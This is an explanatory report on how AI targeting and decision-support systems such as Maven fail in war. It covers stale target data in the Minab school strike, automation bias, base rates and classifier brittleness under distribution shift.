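# How AI targeting and decision systems fail in war: speed, brittleness, spoofing and fielding before testing

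## How AI is used in a strike and what counts as an error

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to find and rank targets, advise commanders and steer weapons in flight. Some of the software recognises objects in pictures, and some uses large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to read and write text. Most of it does work that intelligence analysts and staff officers used to do by hand, rather than firing weapons, and its main attraction is speed. It is harder to establish whether the resulting decisions are also better, which depends on the stage of a strike at which the software is used and on what counts as an error.

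### One strike along the kill chain

The kill chain is the sequence of finding a possible target, identifying it, approving a strike, carrying it out and assessing the result. US doctrine divides it into six steps (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess), and AI can play some part in each. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, works through an imagined strike to show where AI fits in.

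Analysts begin by asking the system for targets in their area. The system uses image recognition to find concealed vehicles in satellite images of one site. Developers train a neural network on pictures that people have labelled as tanks, trucks or launchers. Given a new image, the network draws a box around anything it can match and attaches a label and a score. The score reflects how closely the pixels resemble the training pictures. It is not the probability that the vehicle is hostile, still less that a strike on it would be lawful, though someone who sees 0.92 on a screen could easily mistake it for either.

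The system then fuses the image with other sources, in this scenario intercepted calls between enemy commanders and social media posts from civilians who have noticed military movement. Fusion means working out which signals belong to the same object. If the software links an intercepted call to the wrong vehicle, the result is a false report about that vehicle. The mistake is hard to spot afterwards because each piece of evidence is genuine.

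Language models handle the text. They can translate intercepts, summarise reports and answer an analyst's questions. They can also help produce the ranked list of targets that the analysts in the scenario see next, which gives a confidence level, sources and an estimate of the harm to nearby civilians for each target. Real systems already do much of this. The Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, is the US military's main AI-assisted targeting platform. According to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, adding Anthropic's language model Claude in late 2024 let commanders generate lists by type of target, such as radar stations or senior commanders, and rank them by strategic importance.

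An analyst picks a target and asks for ways to strike it, and the software pairs available aircraft or launchers with munitions. The analyst then learns that the target is about to move and asks for new options that use only forces already in position. The only munition available has a larger blast radius, so the estimate of civilian harm changes, and the commander and a military lawyer must weigh that against the chance of losing the target. Nothing has malfunctioned, but the software has already determined which options they see and the estimates that accompany them.

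A different kind of AI may take over in the last seconds of flight. Jamming often cuts the radio link between a drone and its operator, but many newer systems in Ukraine can stay locked on a target without it, according to *Ukraine bets on battlefield AI as the race for weapons autonomy intensifies*, an Associated Press report carried by NDTV. After impact, Maven can review damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes, Klare writes, so an error in a damage report can lead to an error in the next list.

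Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objects to talk of "the AI" in a strike. In an interview for Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, Khlaaf described a series of algorithms, each with its own flaws, that feed into one another. Errors can accumulate across such a series. If five steps were each right 95% of the time, their errors were independent and nobody caught any, the whole chain would be right only 77% of the time.

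### Advice and autonomy

A decision-support system is software that analyses intelligence and proposes or ranks targets or actions, but leaves the decision to a person. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. In the imagined strike, everything up to the launch is decision support. Guidance in the final seconds is a borderline case. The drone does not count as an autonomous weapon, because a person chose the target. But if its lock slips from a truck to the car alongside, the software has in effect selected a new target, and nobody can call the drone off because the link is down.

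Much policy depends on this distinction. For example, the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not cover decision-support systems. Rosen and Anderson-Samways attribute this exclusion to a flawed presumption that such systems preserve human judgment.

Khlaaf calls the separation "pretty superficial in practice". People under pressure tend to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it (automation bias), and a person who approves by habit adds little beyond a signature. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) quotes an Israeli intelligence source who spent about 20 seconds on each target that one system had proposed, and who claimed to have added no value beyond "a stamp of approval". Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, goes further and argues that AI made mass bombardment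 look like thousands of legally defensible decisions, which would mean the approvals were never much of a check.

US commanders answer that people always make the final decision. That may well be true, but the objection is about what that decision consists of. Still, in one of Khlaaf's own examples, a person did catch the software's error. Israeli forces used a language model to translate intercepted Arabic, and it mistranslated a word for "payment" as "payload", which put people on a target list. The line between advice and autonomy is therefore real in some headquarters and nominal in others, depending on whether the reviewer has time and some evidence other than the software's own summary. You can't tell that from a product's label.

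### What is in use in late 2026

Maven, which grew out of a 2017 project to sort drone footage, has spread quickly in the United States. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that the number of users went from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000 by September. In the same article, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credits Maven with helping US forces to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. That is roughly 340 targets a day, but the figure does not show how many of them the software proposed, or how many were what the target list claimed. The language model inside Maven has also been changing, and test results for one model do not carry over to its replacement. By May the Pentagon had barred Anthropic, which refused to work on autonomous weapons and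 domestic surveillance, and had recruited OpenAI and others to take its place.

Israel's best-known systems are the Gospel, which generates targets, and Lavender, which at one stage marked 37,000 people as potential targets because of apparent links to Hamas. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) also lists Fire Factory, which recommends courses of action, and the Harpy and SkyStriker loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target. Much of the public knowledge about the Gospel and Lavender comes from intelligence personnel who spoke to journalists, and it describes the earlier part of the Gaza war better than current practice.

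Ukraine and Russia put most of their AI effort into drones. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* reports that neither side was using AI drones at scale as late as June 2025. By September 2026, according to *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* (McAuliffe, 2026), both had deployed drones that use AI to navigate, recognise targets and guide themselves to them. The Russian examples include the V2U and a Shahed attack drone with a camera and an AI module, first confirmed in combat in June 2025. Ukrainian forces intercepted a V2U near Pokrovsk in October 2025, and Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine has changed* describes it as selecting its own targets.

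If that description is right, the V2U is an autonomous weapon, but not everyone accepts that such weapons exist yet. McAuliffe writes that a battlefield dominated by them has not arrived. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* cites more than a dozen interviews for the view that no drone yet navigates, detects, selects and strikes by itself. The disagreement is partly about definitions and partly about facts that are hard to check, since developers have products to sell and both armies have reasons to exaggerate or keep quiet.

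The most serious Ukrainian claim comes from a drone developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who has said that around mid-2024 ten drones near Chasiv Yar cut their radio link, searched for Russian soldiers and killed them with no human decision. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the test, and that Ukraine officially fields no such system and prohibits AI in the final stage of interception. That prohibition is hard to reconcile with drones that steer themselves to the target once jamming starts.

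### False positives, false negatives and the base rate

A false positive is something the system wrongly flags as a target, and a false negative is a real target or threat that it misses. The numbers of both depend heavily on the base rate, which is the share of real targets among everything the system looks at.

Suppose 10,000 vehicles pass under a drone's camera and 100 of them are missile launchers, a base rate of 1%. The software flags 90% of the launchers and mistakenly flags 5% of the other vehicles.

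| | Flagged as launcher | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launcher | 90 | 10 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Other vehicle | 495 (false positives) | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

The software classifies 9,495 of the 10,000 vehicles correctly, so its maker could fairly advertise it as 95% accurate. But only 90 of the 585 vehicles it flags, about 15%, are launchers. In an area where 2,000 of the 10,000 vehicles are launchers, the same software would correctly flag 1,800 vehicles and wrongly flag 400, so about 82% of its flags would be right.

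Operators can reduce false positives, at the risk of more misses, by raising the score at which the software flags a vehicle. Say a stricter setting catches 60 of the original 100 launchers and wrongly flags only 50 other vehicles. More than half of the flags are now right, but the software misses 40 launchers. Whether that is an improvement depends on how the flags are used. A crew defending a base against incoming missiles may prefer false alarms to a miss. A strike team can tolerate many false positives if a flag only prompts it to look again, but not if it fires on the strength of the flag. People also make both kinds of error, so a fair test compares both of the software's error rates with those of the staff it assists or replaces, working on the same vehicles.

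Such a table leaves out some of the worst outcomes. The software may label the launcher correctly while the estimate of how many people are in the house next door is far too low.

### The legal duties

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires attackers to target only combatants and military objects, a duty called distinction. A strike based on a false positive targets a person or object the law protects.

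Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage the attacker anticipates. No formula determines what is excessive. Human Rights Watch describes the assessment as a qualitative judgment that depends on context, so it objects to replacing that judgment with a statistical estimate.

Before an attack, planners and commanders must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one, and they must choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm. These duties are called precautions in attack. Human Rights Watch argues that an attacker can meet them only if it can foresee how its system will perform in the conditions at hand.

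The law of war judges attackers by the information reasonably available to them at the time, so a mistaken strike is not automatically a violation. The judgment depends largely on what the attackers could have checked but did not.

### Machine, human or procedure

When a strike goes wrong, people usually argue about whether "the AI" did it, but three different things can have happened. The first is a machine error, in which the software produces a wrong output from sound input while people use it as intended. The mistranslated "payment" is an example, and it was harmless only because a person caught it. The second is a human error, in which someone with adequate information and time makes a mistake, such as mistyping a coordinate or dismissing a report that contradicts the target file.

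An error in the procedure as a whole is harder to see because it can happen when everyone follows the rules, and an audit of any single step may find nothing wrong. For example, a building might stay in a target database for years because no one is responsible for rechecking old entries. The software ranks the outdated entry correctly by its own criteria, and a reviewer with one minute to check it confirms that the proposal matches the database.

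Observers can agree on most of the facts of a strike and still disagree about what kind of error it was. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, treats the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, as a human error over faulty old data, while the essay *Kill Chain* blames "automated bureaucratic machinery". The first diagnosis leads to retraining or disciplining staff, and the second to rebuilding the review process. Sometimes the evidence for any diagnosis is missing. After a 2024 strike in Iraq that killed a student, the US military told Airwars it had "no way of knowing" whether that strike was among those it had targeted with AI.

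Someone assessing a system can consider its possible failures in roughly this order. Target data may be out of date before any software processes it. Changed conditions, such as snow or an unfamiliar type of vehicle, may defeat recognition software that did well on its training images, and a system that finds vehicles reliably may still misjudge which people are combatants. An enemy can deceive the sensors with decoys and false signals, or break into the system and corrupt its data. Haste removes the human checks that might have caught any of these problems. A force that skips tests has to discover the system's weaknesses in combat.

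## Out-of-date target data and the Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli campaign against Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during morning lessons. More than 150 people died, most of them children. The building had once been part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) naval base, and American target data still listed it as part of that base. A force can make this mistake without AI, but AI-assisted targeting draws on the same records, so their accuracy is the first thing to check. The Pentagon has not published its investigation, and most of what the public knows about the American side comes from unnamed officials who spoke to journalists.

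### A school on a former base

Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis written soon after the strike, traces the building's history using New York Times reporting and satellite images. Between 2013 and 2016, a fence was built between the building and the rest of the base. The watchtowers were removed, three public entrances opened, a sports field was painted on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* adds that an outdoor play area is visible on Google Earth from 2017. The school had also been online for years. According to Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, even a scan of Iranian business listings found it.

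The neighbouring buildings still belonged to the IRGC's navy and were a lawful target. A reviewer who asked whether the site was a naval base would therefore have correctly concluded that it was, without learning that one building, at the north-west corner, was no longer part of the base.

Albergotti's sources call the changes in the satellite imagery subtle, while Just Security calls them strong visual markers of a school. Both may be right. Coloured walls are obvious from the street but hard to see from directly overhead. A new wall and a separate entrance are visible from above, but they mean little to someone without an older image for comparison.

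### The 2019 note and the database

In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed that the site had changed and flagged it in a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to the official database the US military uses to develop targets, so the information never reached commanders. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, people reviewed the building several times but nobody updated the database.

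That database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) oversees both it and its automated replacement, MARS, which is years behind schedule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. At least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one. When Bloomberg asked about the flaws and the delay, a DIA spokesperson spoke only in general terms about its analysts' thorough work.

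Outdated target data is a long-standing problem. The Decoder reports that some of the data US forces used in Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old. Just Security cites the 1999 US bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, for which planners reportedly relied on an outdated map.

Reviews can make an old entry look current. Suppose an analyst classifies a building as naval from a photograph taken in 2012. Colleagues review the entry in 2018, 2021 and 2024 by checking that it is complete and agrees with the rest of the file. The entry now carries a 2024 date, though its classification still rests on the 2012 photograph. Software that ranks targets by how recently someone reviewed them would treat it as up to date.

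The age of the imagery suggests that something like this went wrong at Minab. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old, so it would date from about 2019. By then the fence had stood for at least three years and the play area for two. If the date is right, even the old pictures showed a separate building with its own grounds. The old label would then explain the error better than the old imagery, and people seem to have kept using that label without re-examining the pictures.

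Accounts differ on what became of the analyst's warning. The Decoder reports that the note sat in a tool that commanders' staff did not consult. A letter to the defense secretary from the Office of Senator Kaine (2026) says instead that the concerns "were not heeded" and that the school "continued to be revalidated" as a military target. The letter asks what formal procedures exist for analysts to report doubts about a target and for anyone to review the target afterwards. Connecting the military's databases would address the technical gap that The Decoder describes, but it would not be enough if people saw the warning and were free to ignore it.

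### Reviews, vetting and warnings

An outdated entry still has to get past several people before it leads to a strike. The compound at Minab was probably a deliberate target, which planners select in advance from intelligence and satellite images. Albergotti's military sources say it would have been on a list that the US has compiled over decades. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, maintains the list, and military lawyers scrutinise it. People would have reviewed the target again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike.

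If those reviewers had noticed an anomaly, common practice would have been to request a computer-vision check, in which software compares satellite images pixel by pixel to find changes. But the anomaly at Minab was a change that a person could see only by comparing new images with old ones, which is what the software would have done. A reviewer who had not seen that comparison had little reason to request the check. It is unclear whether anyone requested one.

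The lawyers were no better placed to catch the error. According to Just Security, US doctrine puts a military lawyer at each level of the targeting process to confirm that proposed targets are lawful. But legal review relies on the target file and can't correct it, so a lawyer who reads that a building is a naval facility will conclude that it is a lawful target, as a naval facility would be.

Target vetting checks that the intelligence behind a proposed target is accurate and current. It is optional under US doctrine, according to The Decoder, although a former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable for a commander to skip it for the opening strikes of a new campaign. CENTCOM reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it began formal vetting. Just Security reads the same body of doctrine as requiring current target data and a review of all available intelligence,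 rather than reliance on the database's label. A commander thus has a duty to verify the data but may skip the main procedure for doing so.

Human Rights Watch (2026) notes that US forces had improved their targeting process in recent years by using several intelligence sources per target, having teams advise on the civilian surroundings, and confirming that each target was lawful before approving it. Some of those teams were largely gone by February because the Pentagon had cut its civilian-protection staff by 90% (Michigan Public, 2026).

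In July 2026, CNN cited three sources who alleged that senior officials had received messages that the intelligence behind the target list needed fresh vetting, according to Common Dreams. The alerts were part of the Pentagon's platform for developing targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Cohen writes in CNN's follow-up, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence*, that commanders approved strikes anyway, including the one that hit the school. Two of the sources said the reason was "expediency" in the rush to supply targets for the start of the war.

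The alerts are consistent with the finding that the 2019 note never reached commanders. The note recorded a change to one particular building, while the alerts, as CNN's sources describe them, were general warnings that intelligence on targets in Iran was badly out of date. A commander who sees the same alert on a large part of the list can't tell which entries are wrong, and may stop noticing it. The note would have been much harder to dismiss, but it was in the wrong system.

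CENTCOM created target coordinates from outdated DIA information, according to *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, a March CNN report published by KSL.

### The strike and its toll

The missiles struck between about 10:00 and 10:45 a.m. on a Saturday, the first day of the Iranian working week. Just Security reports that between 170 and 264 pupils were present, most of them girls aged 7 to 12. In its account, three missiles hit the compound. After the first, the principal moved pupils into an interior prayer room and phoned parents to collect them. The second missile hit that room, and the third probably landed nearby.

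Other counts are lower. AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that at least one US missile struck the school. Newswav, relying on satellite images, describes at least six precise strikes inside the naval compound and a seventh that appears to have hit the school directly. The number matters because if several missiles hit the school in turn, someone may have had a chance to see the result of the first and stop the rest, unless the crew had programmed all of them in advance and nobody was looking. Just Security treats this as a question the investigation has to resolve.

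Counts of the dead also vary. Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, gives the two most detailed.

| Who counted | Dead | Children among them | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN fact-finding mission | 157 | 123 | Shalev |
| Prosecutor in Minab | 156 | 120 | Shalev |
| Iranian state media | 168 | most | AP |
| Iranian state media | 182 | 168 | Cohen |

Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026) puts the toll at 175 or more, and Just Security gives at least 165. The two state media rows in the table look like versions of one number, since 168 is the total in one and the number of children in the other. The prosecutor's list of 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver and a pharmacy technician adds up to 155, one short of his own total. But he and the UN investigators give nearly the same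 total, and both break it down, so a toll in the high 150s is the most credible estimate. AP notes that nobody has produced a final toll.

### The inquiries and the legal assessment

Donald Trump at first blamed Iran, which has no Tomahawks. Within about two weeks, news organisations reported that a preliminary US military inquiry considered American forces likely responsible.

After a notable strike, the military normally carries out a battle damage assessment in three stages. The first two cover basic questions, such as whether the missile hit the intended target, and analysts finished them within a week for the Minab strike. In the third, the DIA usually reviews all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Cohen reports that nobody had ordered this stage by early July, which the sources called unprecedented for such a notable strike. A US official, however, told CNN that the Pentagon intended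 to replace the third stage with a separate investigation by a general from outside CENTCOM. That general submitted a first version in April. CENTCOM has held on to it since, and the official said the delay was due to a need to look further into failures that went back years.

Cohen's sources also say that CENTCOM shared what it learned from interviews with only a handful of officers. If so, crews and planners who were still striking Iran could not learn from the error. In May, the CENTCOM commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, conceded only that the incident "correlated" with an American strike. Trump told Fox News in July that he did not think there could be a conclusive report.

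Without the investigation, lawyers have had to work from public evidence. Just Security's analysis separates a violation of the law of war from a war crime. It finds that the strike was on its face a breach of distinction because the building was civilian, though the United States holds that a reasonable, good-faith belief that a target is military satisfies the duty. Failing to take feasible steps to verify the target would be a separate breach. This seems the stronger charge, because the building was a fixed object, its new use was visible in unclassified images, and feasible steps would almost certainly include checking them.

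A war crime is harder to establish. The Rome Statute, the International Criminal Court's founding treaty, requires intent and knowledge, and Just Security doubts that a stale database entry would meet that standard. (The United States is not a party to the treaty.) Commanders can be liable for what they knew or consciously disregarded, but Just Security considered this unlikely without evidence that they had been specifically warned of the misclassification. The alerts CNN reported in July come closer to such a warning but do not clearly qualify, since they concerned old data in general. Just Security considers a charge of dereliction of duty under American military law more realistic, as it does not require intent. That law applies only to people in uniform, so civilian analysts could not be charged under it. The Asser Institute also discusses whether a mistake rules out criminal responsibility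 for commanders.

In September, the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran went further and found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, as Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) reports. The experts concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile or spillover from the attack on the base. This does not mean that anyone meant to kill schoolchildren, since planners would also have aimed at the building if their data wrongly labelled it a military target.

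The two assessments differ partly because they apply different tests. Reasonable grounds is a much lower standard than the proof a criminal court needs, and the offence Just Security examined most closely, intentionally directing attacks at civilian objects, is not the one the mission named. The White House and the State Department rejected the mission's findings and attacked the UN Human Rights Council, which set it up. The legal argument has continued, most recently in *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026).

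### How much of the blame belongs to AI

People suspected AI almost at once because the US military was using Maven and Claude on a large scale in the same campaign. The first officials to comment told The New York Times (2026) in March that new technology was an unlikely cause and that the strike was probably the result of ordinary human error. They said Claude did not directly create targets but worked with Maven and other software to identify points of interest.

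Albergotti's sources said the military mostly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets, whereas people had put the Minab compound on a list long before. They said analysts had missed public information about the school or failed to enter it. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error because it can take in far more information than a human-led process, and that a closer look at the imagery or a simple internet search could have prevented the strike.

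Bloomberg's September account, which draws on officials familiar with the investigation, complicates this. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises the causes Bloomberg listed: outdated intelligence, a wrong classification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. Bloomberg also reported that Maven recommended the site as a target, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a human had made the final decision.

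These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. The wrong label came from people and an old database, and nobody claims that AI created it. Albergotti's version of its origin has held up. The later reporting concerns what happened to the label afterwards. Just Security had already written in March that if Maven took in old DIA codes without a step to verify them, it may have "laundered" the error by making an unchecked entry look like the product of analysis. Maven could also have recommended the target while a human made the decision, which would be consistent with the Pentagon's position that Maven does not select targets independently.

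Bloomberg's account of AI's role deserves more weight than the denials in March, because its sources knew the findings of an investigation that had not yet reported when officials made those denials. But "heavy reliance" could mean several things. Staff may have assumed that the platform would catch out-of-date entries, or they may have treated its ranking as a sign that someone had already checked. The phrase might also mean only that the software produced targets faster than people could review them. Each problem would need a different fix, and it's impossible to say which occurred without the report.

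Without the software, the wrong entry would still have been on the list, and people had already bombed the wrong building in Belgrade with no AI involved. But a slower process would have put fewer targets into the first day, and reviewers might have had time to act on the alerts. So AI was probably neither necessary for the error nor irrelevant to it. RUSI's verdict of human error describes how the mistake began, but an error in the procedure as a whole better explains why it went uncorrected despite a 2019 note, several reviews and a set of automated alerts.

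### Changes to Maven and to target reviews

CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven after the strike. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting, says the platform can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts work out whether a building is military or civilian. The military has added more open-source information, which gives analysts a better picture of civilian activity near a target. It has also strengthened its procedures for reviewing and updating planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

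These changes address the right problem and would plausibly have identified the school, but they are seriously limited because Maven cannot correct the authoritative databases. If the new software flags a building as a probable clinic and an analyst agrees, the analyst can drop it from that day's list, but the official entry will still label it a barracks until someone at the responsible agency changes it. Any other system that reads the database will get the old label, and Maven may too at the next update. The same problem occurred in 2019, when one tool had the correct information but the official record was still wrong.

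The Yeshiva World reports that some defense officials and outside experts still expect outdated intelligence to cause deadly errors. That seems right as long as MARS is late and people must enter corrections by hand. If CNN's sources are correct, alerts existed before the strike, so better alerts will help only if commanders can no longer proceed despite them.

### Checking target data before a strike

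Anyone judging whether a system is fit to help decide a strike can start by checking the dates it displays. Each entry should show when a sensor or a person last observed the object, when an analyst last interpreted that observation, and when someone last reviewed the file. A single "last updated" field is not enough. The observation date matters most, because without it a reviewer can't tell whether a recently approved entry relies on old information.

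A reviewer can estimate the share of wrong entries by drawing a random sample and comparing each entry with a new image. If a sample of 100 turns up no errors, the true share could still be as high as about 3%, because the upper limit at 95% confidence is roughly three divided by the sample size. The Decoder reports that Maven suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day in Iran, and 3% of those would be 30 wrong entries. Most would probably be empty sheds or disused depots, but a clean sample of 100 can't rule out a school. The reviewer should therefore check every target near homes and use sampling only for the rest.

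Links between databases are easy to test, but it is also easy to assume they work. The reviewer can enter a harmless correction in each tool that analysts use and see whether, and how quickly, it reaches the screen of the person who approves strikes. To test the other direction, the reviewer should remove a target in the targeting platform, refresh the data, and see whether the target comes back. The first test would have failed at Minab. The limit on Maven's access to the official records suggests that the second might fail today.

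Searching public sources takes little effort by comparison. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that an automated comparison with services like Google Maps could flag anomalies for human review. This is the most convincing part of the argument that AI can reduce error, because software can check every target on a list against maps, business listings and school websites, which no staff has time to do by hand. A school listing is a reason to pause and investigate, but finding no listing proves little, because many village clinics aren't online.

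When a target fails the check, the system can display a warning or block the target until a named person has verified it. A warning keeps commanders flexible, but CNN's account suggests it may do little on the eve of a war. A block could freeze a large part of an old list just when commanders most want to use it. That delay matters less for buildings, because they stay where they are, and less still for the side that chooses when the war begins, because it can refresh its list beforehand. A moving launcher could be gone before anyone verifies it, so a force might reasonably set separate rules for launchers and buildings.

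Finally, the reviewer should find out who can refuse a target and what happens when they do. A workable rule would suspend a target as soon as an analyst objects, and require whoever reinstates it to record a reason and the new evidence. The military also needs enough people who know how to raise such an objection. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said targeting had become a moribund career field during two decades of counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to fill the posts.

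## Recognition when the battlefield differs from the training data

A force with current target records can still misread what its cameras show. When US staff used Maven on Russian forces in Ukraine in early 2022, image-recognition models that had worked over deserts could not pick out tanks in the snow. Researchers call the cause distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it processes in use. A model is brittle if its performance falls sharply under changes that a person could handle. Much of the public evidence on Maven's brittleness comes from one reporter, Katrina Manson of Bloomberg, author of the 2026 book *Project Maven*, so figures that seem to confirm one another often come from the same source.

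### What a classifier learns

An image classifier turns a picture into a long list of numbers, then multiplies and adds them in many layers to produce one raw score for each possible label. The multipliers, called weights, hold what the network has learned. During training, developers feed in a labelled picture, measure how far the scores are from the right answer, and shift every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. They repeat this for thousands of pictures, and a single Maven model might need 10,000, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book.

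The network is never given a definition of a tank. It learns whatever patterns separated tanks from everything else in the training pictures. If most of the tanks stood on pale sand, the contrast with the sand may count for as much as the gun barrel. Snow removes that contrast and blurs the outline. If the training pictures showed tanks from the side, a sensor looking straight down records a different shape, the roof of the turret. A tank that has lost its turret, or gained a metal cage against drones, also no longer matches the learned shape. The classifier can only compare patterns, so it can't reason from the remaining tracks and hull as a person can.

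Bad labels also make recognition worse, because the network learns them as readily as good ones. Maven's first labellers were volunteers from the armed services. Manson told The Wire China that their work was inconsistent and that some got so fed up they scrawled expletives on the images.

### New pictures, new base rates and new meanings

Distribution shift takes three forms, and each needs a different remedy. In the simplest, the same kinds of objects appear in pictures that look different. Maven's models had a success rate of about 70% in Afghanistan, but in the Philippines, where the background was green jungle, accuracy fell to 30% or lower. The remedy is to collect and label pictures from the new place.

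A change in the base rate, here the share of large vehicles that are tanks, can do harm even when every picture looks familiar. Suppose developers train a model on a road where half the large vehicles are tanks, and vehicles scoring 0.90 there are tanks 90% of the time, which is odds of 9 to 1. The army then uses the model in farmland where one large vehicle in 100 is a tank, so the odds before seeing a picture are 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 1. Multiplying 9 by 1/99 gives odds of 1 to 11, so a vehicle with the same score now has about an 8% chance of being a tank. Correcting the scores requires no new training pictures, but someone has to estimate the new base rate and remember to do the simple arithmetic, and the estimate may be poor in the middle of a war.

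An object's appearance can also stop being a reliable sign of whether it is a target. Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025) describes a hypothetical model that labels a friendly force's Soviet-era T-72 tank hostile with 89% confidence because it matches the enemy tanks in the training data. A sharper image would not help, since the two sides' tanks look alike. The system needs other information, such as a record of where friendly units are. *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support* (Viveros Álvarez, 2024) gives a case that is worse for civilians, in which enemy fighters misuse one ambulance or school bus and the system begins to treat all such vehicles as legitimate targets.

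### Why a model can be confident and wrong

A model is calibrated if its confidence scores match how often it is right. It should be right about 90% of the objects it labels with a score of 0.9, and 60% of those it labels with a score of 0.6. Analysts check this by grouping past outputs by score and counting the correct ones in each group. A model can be calibrated without being very accurate. If it is right only 60% of the time but gives scores of 0.6, its users can allow for its errors.

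The usual way of producing scores makes overconfidence easy. Say the raw scores for a vehicle are 5 for tank, 2 for truck and 1 for launcher. The standard formula, called softmax, raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to each of these powers and divides each result by the total:

tank score = e⁵ / (e⁵ + e² + e¹) = 148.4 / 158.5 ≈ 0.94

The formula compares the labels only with one another. A haystack that resembles a tank more than it resembles a truck or a launcher can also produce an output of 0.94, because there is no label for "none of these". Early Maven models labelled clouds as school buses. Developers can add a "none of these" label, but they can't collect examples of everything a battlefield might contain.

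An article in Small Wars Journal proposes that screens show a margin for calibration error next to each confidence score, such as plus or minus 15 points next to "92% confident". This would improve on a bare score, but the margin would be based on the training distribution, so in unfamiliar conditions it is likely to be wrong for the same reason as the score.

### The Air Force test and the Maven figures

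The best-known case of overconfidence is a US Air Force test that Major General Daniel Simpson described in 2021. An experimental program first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then from a second sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent" of the time but was confident that it was right 90% of the time (*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*). He blamed the training data and did not think the Air Force should give up on such tools.

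*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), which Air Force Times also carried, later overstated the result by reporting that the program scored 25% "in real conditions", when it was a test of an experimental tool. Simpson's number was a spoken estimate, with no count of images behind it. The angle and the number of missiles changed together, so nobody can tell from this account which change lowered the accuracy. The account is good evidence that a large gap between confidence and accuracy can occur, but it doesn't show how often this happens in systems that forces use today.

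According to the Kyiv Independent, Bloomberg's 2024 figures show that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven was closer to 60% and fell to 30% in snow. Livingstone applies the same figures to "objects" in general and to bad weather or poor visibility, which makes them sound broader than a result about tanks and snow. The comparison also lacks the soldiers' own score in snow. If they dropped to 50%, the gap in snow would be 20 points, slightly less than the gap overall.

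| Setting | Reported result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan | 70% success | *Point, click, destroy* |
| Philippines | 30% accuracy or lower | The Wire China |
| Ukraine, early 2022, before retraining | detection scores of 10–30% | The Wire China |
| Tanks, various imagery, 2024 | Maven about 60%, soldiers 84% | Kyiv Independent |
| Tanks in snow, 2024 | Maven 30% | Kyiv Independent |

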